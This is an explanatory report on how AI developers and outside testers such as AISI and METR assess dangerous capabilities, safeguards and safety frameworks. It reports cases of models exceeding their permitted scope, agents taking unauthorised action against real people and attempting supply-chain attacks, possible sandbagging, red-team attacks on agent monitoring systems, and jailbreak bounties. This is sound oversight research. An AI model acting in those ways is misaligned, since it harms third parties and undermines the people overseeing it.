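A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero on it, even if it could answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI therefore ran some tests on versions with some or all of their refusal training removed, often called helpful-only models. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.5 a computer with hacking tools already installed. Meta gave Muse Spark powerful processors for its AI research tasks and a way to condense its notes during long cyber tasks. Google DeepMind used Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing time on each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did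 significantly worse on cyber tests with Deep Think than without it, so more computing time does not always reveal more of a model's ability.

The institute found no elicitation for Grok 4.1 beyond the removal of safeguards, and its reviewers called xAI's elicitation weak. This makes xAI's finding that the model was well below human experts in cybersecurity less reassuring.

### The missing uplift trials

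None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial on the model in the comparison. This is a serious gap because much laboratory work depends on skills that nobody writes down.

Some leading developers had better evidence for earlier models. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic ran two trials with Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert biologist, and in the other, PhD-level scientists tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, in a physical laboratory. It compared novices who could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from this trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI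 since the GPT-5 system card.

Some companies can defend leaving out a trial more easily than others. Anthropic already protected Opus 4.7 as if it could help people make known weapons, so a trial with novices would probably not have changed what the company did. Google DeepMind claimed that its model remained below the threshold, and a trial on an older model is weak support for that claim. However, new models come out so quickly that a careful laboratory study could easily finish after the model it tested had been replaced. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026.

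### Tests that have become too easy

For years, a standard way to test hacking ability was to hide a piece of text in deliberately flawed software and ask the model to break in and find it. By the first half of 2026, the strongest models could solve almost all of these puzzles. Opus 4.7 scored 96% on 35 Cybench puzzles, and GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's own professional-level set, meaning it scored too high for the test to measure further improvement. A saturated test shows only that a model has at least a certain level of skill, so the result cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

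The leaders responded with harder tests, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic used 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws, as well as attacks on part of the Firefox browser. In a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Opus 4.7 completed about five hours' worth of a task that would take a human more than ten. Anthropic had tried to limit the model's cyber abilities during training, so these results may understate what its methods can produce. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software. It rated the model below "Critical" because GPT-5.5 could not produce a complete working attack on such targets without help.

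That distinction did not last long. On 3 September 2026, three months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI published the system card for the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The harder tests left room to see this change, which the old puzzles could not have shown.

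Anthropic's safety framework set no equivalent cyber threshold for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Without a shared test, it is impossible to tell how much of the apparent contrast with OpenAI's finding about Astra comes from the models and how much from the companies' definitions.

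### The newest models

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is open to everyone, has stronger biology and cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, eight days after Anthropic's release. This comparison covers only these two companies, so it supports no conclusions about how Google's Gemini 4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were tested.

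| Risk area | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons | High |
| Cyber | Tested, but not as part of the safety-framework assessment | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Company judged the threshold not crossed | High |
| Misalignment | Risk judged low | Tested; not one of the three categories with risk tiers |
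| Manipulation | Simulated influence campaigns | Not one of the three categories with risk tiers |

OpenAI's ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and the three categories from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The ratings are a large change from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated a tier lower in both cyber and AI research. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same ratings as Astra in biology and cyber but remains below "High" in AI research.

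Anthropic's biology testing has moved closer to an uplift trial but is not quite one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The model helped people produce research plans much faster, but graders doubted that the plans would work and gave none more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

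These are estimates of what people could have done without the model, which a trial with a control group would have measured. People who have just used a helpful tool may exaggerate how much they needed it. But the exercise does test something close to the real concern, which is what a skilled team can achieve with the model's help. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that the company has not said what result would have counted as reaching it.

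Anthropic has also changed that threshold. When it released Mythos 5 in June, the company said its judgement that the model fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company has since found that Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 fall short of CB-2, but these findings may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones because the threshold changed.

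OpenAI has concentrated on what the model can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new exploratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 Astra estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using a small sample of 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and is graded separately on accuracy and originality. In the third, which Sequitur Research designed, it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests come closer to measuring scientific judgement than exam questions do. SecureBio ran its own tests and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no sudden leap in biological ability.

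Automated AI research is now the most disputed area. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It later decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz disagrees with that decision, citing METR's estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to a doubling, the result depends mainly on how the company measures the speed-up.

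Misalignment testing has grown a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on alignment and on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Some tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. A new test measures how often a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures need a date as well as a model name, because OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, less than three weeks after publishing the card, and added Astra's new results in an appendix.

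### What a missing report shows

A developer that reports no test may still have run one privately. OpenAI described its other tests on GPT-5.5 at length but reported none for manipulation, so it probably ran no formal manipulation test that it considered important to the release. Mistral reported no tests in any area, which makes it much harder to infer whether it ran any.

Publication habits explain much of the difference between developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, but the amount of safety information depended mainly on who had made the model and almost not at all on the model's popularity. Meta's and Google's cards often mentioned safety topics, while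 Alibaba's Qwen cards seldom did. A lack of safety information in a Qwen card therefore partly reflects how Alibaba writes its cards.

A card's mention of a danger does not show that anyone tested for it. Chae and colleagues found words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 of the 500 cards, but safety sections often contained only general warnings, without explaining how anyone had tested the model or where it had failed.

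The Future of Life Institute lists no misalignment test for Qwen 3.5 Max, yet its reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai told outsiders that it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety tests, but without details of those tests, outsiders cannot tell whether they covered biological weapons or only offensive language.

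When a developer publishes no report on a dangerous capability, customers, regulators and other researchers must either trust that the model is safe in that respect or test it themselves. They can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but other people may already have downloaded it by the time testers find a problem.

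## Who outside the company checks a model, and on what terms?

Outsiders who want to check a closed model usually need the developer's permission, and the developer's terms affect what they can find and publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that four of the nine companies in its index reported external testing of their flagship model before release. None reported an independent review of its own tests of that model.

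### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Review falls between external testing and a full audit. An outsider reads the company's evidence and judges whether it supports the company's conclusions, but doesn't necessarily check whether the company followed its own policy. A company could do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For instance, it could write a careful report on a model and then release the model in breach of its policy.

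The clearest examples of outside review come from METR's work on Anthropic. In a trial run in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage human work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

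Later reviews were sometimes harsh. In March 2026 METR found that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly. Two months later METR judged that Anthropic's February report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The report also drew heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave it out. Anthropic still had no independent review to report for Opus 4.7, probably because these reviews covered an earlier model or the company as a whole.

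Full audits are rarer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit needs deep access to non-public information, and they describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in seeing more of them, but the low rating also applies to their own work.

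Auditing is difficult partly because companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the test it promised, but the audit provides little evidence about safety if nobody knows what a good score means. Illinois has nevertheless enacted a law requiring audits.

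### The terms at each company

The table lists some of the external checks from 2025 and 2026 and what is known of their terms.

| Developer | External checks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AISI, METR and SecureBio tested models | Up to three weeks for the flagship in the July index; cyber safeguards off for the UK tests published in December |
| Anthropic | AISI and METR tested models; METR also reviewed risk reports | Eleven weeks for METR's study of research speed; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
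| Google DeepMind | METR tested internal models | Up to three weeks for the flagship in the July index; the company could approve which non-public evidence METR used |
| Meta | METR tested internal models | The company could approve which non-public evidence METR used |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open weights, so testers did not need permission |

In one project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models the companies were using internally and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what METR could make public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

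Three weeks may be too short for testers to find everything a model can do, because they have to learn how it behaves, build tools for it and work out why it fails. A short test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to indicate one the model doesn't have. Limits on computing have a similar effect. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing changed both its measured capability and how fast the whole field appeared to be advancing.

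Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, while testing with them on shows how well the public version is protected. SecureBio needed both settings in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to show how much an early version depended on its external filters.

Testers also need to know how the company trained the model. A model might do well on a test because its training data included the answers, or badly because it was deliberately underperforming. For its 2025 test of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about these issues. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But METR had limited means of checking those answers.

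Payment is a more familiar source of bias. Companies say that what they pay testers never depends on the findings. But a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to word a bad result gently, because the company can hire someone else next time. Government institutes run on public money, and METR relies mostly on donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies also give METR free access to their models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use.

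A developer's control over publication can distort the public record even when the testers' work is sound. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If a company can remove evidence from a report but not change its conclusion, readers learn the conclusion but have to trust the reasoning behind it. As a partial remedy, METR has negotiated an agreement with Anthropic that lets it say that the company redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

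Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because outsiders can leak information or have it stolen. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. More alarmingly, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people then install.

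### The government testers

Britain set up its AI institute, AISI, in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, and how models behave when nobody has told them to do harm. It has depended on developers' cooperation to study closed models. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, and it has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

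The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The two institutes also test open-weight models. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tests. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to the July index, Z.ai and DeepSeek had published little or nothing about the cyber risks of their flagships, so a foreign government has supplied some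 of the missing evidence. However, testing a finished model does not show what the company knew when it released it.

A government institute that tests models under a voluntary arrangement has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and a government that wants AI investment may not welcome bad news about an important investor. Still, an institute that sells no product and earns no fee has fewer reasons than most other testers to assess a model too favorably.

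### What the UK tests found in December

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI published results for OpenAI's two newest flagship models and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to find out whether a model could discover its own way in. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

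The test took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
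| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the network to last much longer.

No model had completed the institute's older and easier corporate network until April, when AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps.

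The December results also show how much a time limit can matter. GPT-6 Astra's eleven successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so at least six took that long or longer. If the institute had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded those six as failures and might have reported that the model succeeded less than half the time.

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. This is useful confirmation because OpenAI did not build the network. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't measure how well OpenAI's safeguards protect the public version.

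*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reports clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges (compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 30% of the medium ones (compared with 15%) and 39% of the hard ones (compared with 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Irregular and the institute both found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but a reader who saw only the institute's results might think GPT-6 Astra could break into almost any system.

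External testers can also find behaviour that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permitted scope in a test designed to prompt it to do so. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, the same model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the situations were different, but AISI's result makes OpenAI's perfect score much less reassuring.

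The public gains less from such work when the results come out after a model's release. The institute finished its four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. People outside the two organisations learned the results two weeks after the release.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic examined how much AI was accelerating the company's development of better AI, rather than evaluating a single model. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

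Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and its own forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

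Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

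METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would then have raised it by a factor of 1.8. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.24 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.6 for its high figure of 3. The threshold in Anthropic's safety framework is a sustained doubling caused by AI, which falls within this range, so METR's estimates don't show whether the company had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed it.

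Readers cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where the missing evidence mattered, but it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

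On the same day, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was defensible, but it would have fitted a factor of 1.3 equally well, so outside readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

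METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In October Anthropic began giving METR wider access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

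Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

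METR publicly disputed two of Anthropic's reports in one year, which suggests that these ties have not made it timid. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make the company hand over a document, publish a number or delay a model.

### When developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for signs of misalignment. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to test whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made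 fewer false statements but were less useful.

A rival developer has the skill and computing power that many outsiders lack. It also has a commercial reason to find fault, and a reason to hold back criticism if its own models will be tested next. The companies tested models that were already public, so the exercise could not have delayed a release.

Since then METR has gone further and tested the internal models of four companies. Its staff have also attacked the systems that two of them use to monitor their own AI agents. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, in a project published in March 2026. Another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with results in October. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. Comparing the two companies is still difficult because Anthropic opened only part of its monitoring to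 the test and the projects took place seven months apart.

### Rewards for reported flaws

Companies also pay members of the public who report flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. Most began as software security programmes, and some exclude the model's behaviour. OpenAI raised the top reward in its main programme to $100,000 in 2025, but that programme did not pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Google launched a programme for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. This programme also excluded jailbreaks, along with alignment problems, and Google asked people to report both through the product's feedback button.

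Under rules that exclude jailbreaks, someone who gets weapons advice out of the model may earn nothing, even though finding a way into a customer's account can earn a large sum. The argument for excluding jailbreaks is that a security flaw usually has a definite fix, whereas a jailbreak may be one of thousands of variations, and fixing it may take more training.

Separate programmes have filled part of that gap. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters for chemical and biological weapons, meaning a single method that works across many dangerous questions. Two months later OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person who could get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten biology questions with one jailbreak. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic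 risks.

An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the people best able to break it may not have applied or may prefer to keep their method secret. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

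## What do written safety frameworks promise, and have the promises held?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and the most detailed review gave the best one about a third of the available marks. Most of the promises are worded too loosely for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. Companies have since rewritten many of the promises, more often to weaken them than to strengthen them, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause development if it cannot make a model safe enough. But OpenAI did stop some training in August 2026, when a model came close to the company's highest threshold.

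### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve texts against 65 weighted criteria. Working at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, they adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the decisions. Scores run from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider".

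| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
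| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of peers | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. Here is the same calculation for three invented companies and three equally weighted criteria.

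| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines its thresholds | 75% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Hires an outside auditor | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Sets out when it would stop | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 20% | 15% | 50% |

None of the three scores above 25%, but a company that combined A's thresholds, B's auditor and C's stopping rule would score 50%. The real figure of 51% is also a composite rather than any existing framework's score. It estimates how much a company could promise using only wording that some other company has already accepted.

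The 51% is probably too low. It is the average of the four dimension figures, and the 28% for analysing risks is OpenAI's own score, even though OpenAI was not the best on every criterion in that dimension. For example, OpenAI got 10% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of capability, while G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 90%. A company that combined their strengths would score above 28% for analysing risks.

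Companies may find it easy to make promises about situations they never expect to face. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Some weaknesses were industry-wide. Eight companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, although Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis.

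Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so system cards, research and actual behaviour did not count. This is why Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, which does much better than Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index. They also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. They deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it takes a third of the precautions it should.

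### What an outsider could check

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed differ most visibly in how they define thresholds, who makes decisions and when development would stop.

| Subject | Company and wording | An outsider can check | An outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | OpenAI: a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | Release dates | Progress on unreleased models, or what OpenAI counts as a generation |
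| Threshold for weapons | Google DeepMind: "uplift in reference scenarios" | Whether the company announces that a model has reached it | What the scenarios are, or how much uplift is enough |
| Final decision | Anthropic: the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" | Who holds the two posts | What advice they received, or whether they overruled it |
| Halting | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | A shutdown that users notice | Whether xAI ever considered one and decided against it |

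OpenAI's research threshold is one of the few that include a number. Its threshold for "High" biological capability is vaguer, because a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date at least keeps the baseline from rising as other companies release stronger models.

A promise can include numbers and still be hard to check. xAI described the harm it wants to prevent as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It did not say how likely that harm would have to be before it held a model back, so it could accept either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance without breaking its word. None of the twelve companies stated the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability.

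OpenAI gave the fullest account of who can overrule whom. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, can accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. These written checks are real, but an outsider would learn of a reversal only if OpenAI announced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would want from its safeguards against misuse.

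The wording of a framework matters most in its commitments to halt. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues graded how firm such commitments were, and the highest score was 50%, shared by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Outsiders have caught some failures to keep these promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds. In August 2025 xAI published a final version without those thresholds. Readers can see the change by comparing the two documents, but not from the final version alone.

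### Promises that depend on competitors

Several companies reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors already pose. Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison into its threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

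Suppose one company releases a poorly protected model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A second company, with a rule like Meta's, concludes that its own equally capable model has not reached the threshold because it is no longer unique. A third, with a rule like Anthropic's, lowers its safeguards because its model would add little to the existing danger. The second and third companies have both complied with their frameworks, but there are now three poorly protected models, and shutting down the first would no longer remove the danger.

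Anthropic's clause became broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it to the policy's first version in 2023, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

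### Changes that readers were not told about

Whether a company has kept a promise depends partly on which version of the promise one reads. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often companies change a commitment without saying so. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments, including those new in the later version.

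For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change is material if it alters any of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a result

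Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore a material change, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", because such a list defines what the promise covers. Tidying up a sentence or dropping an item that follows "for example" is not material.

The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu called a change announced if a reader of that account would learn what had happened to the commitment. It was partly announced if the account pointed to the commitment, or to its general type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. A line such as "we revised our testing commitments" would fall into this group, since it doesn't reveal whether the tests became stricter. If the account did not point to the change at all, it was silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

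strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 392 material changes in eight revisions, of which 118 (30%) were unannounced, 134 (34%) were partly announced and 140 (36%) were announced. The lenient rate of 30% counts only the unannounced changes, while the strict rate of 64% also includes the partly announced ones. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

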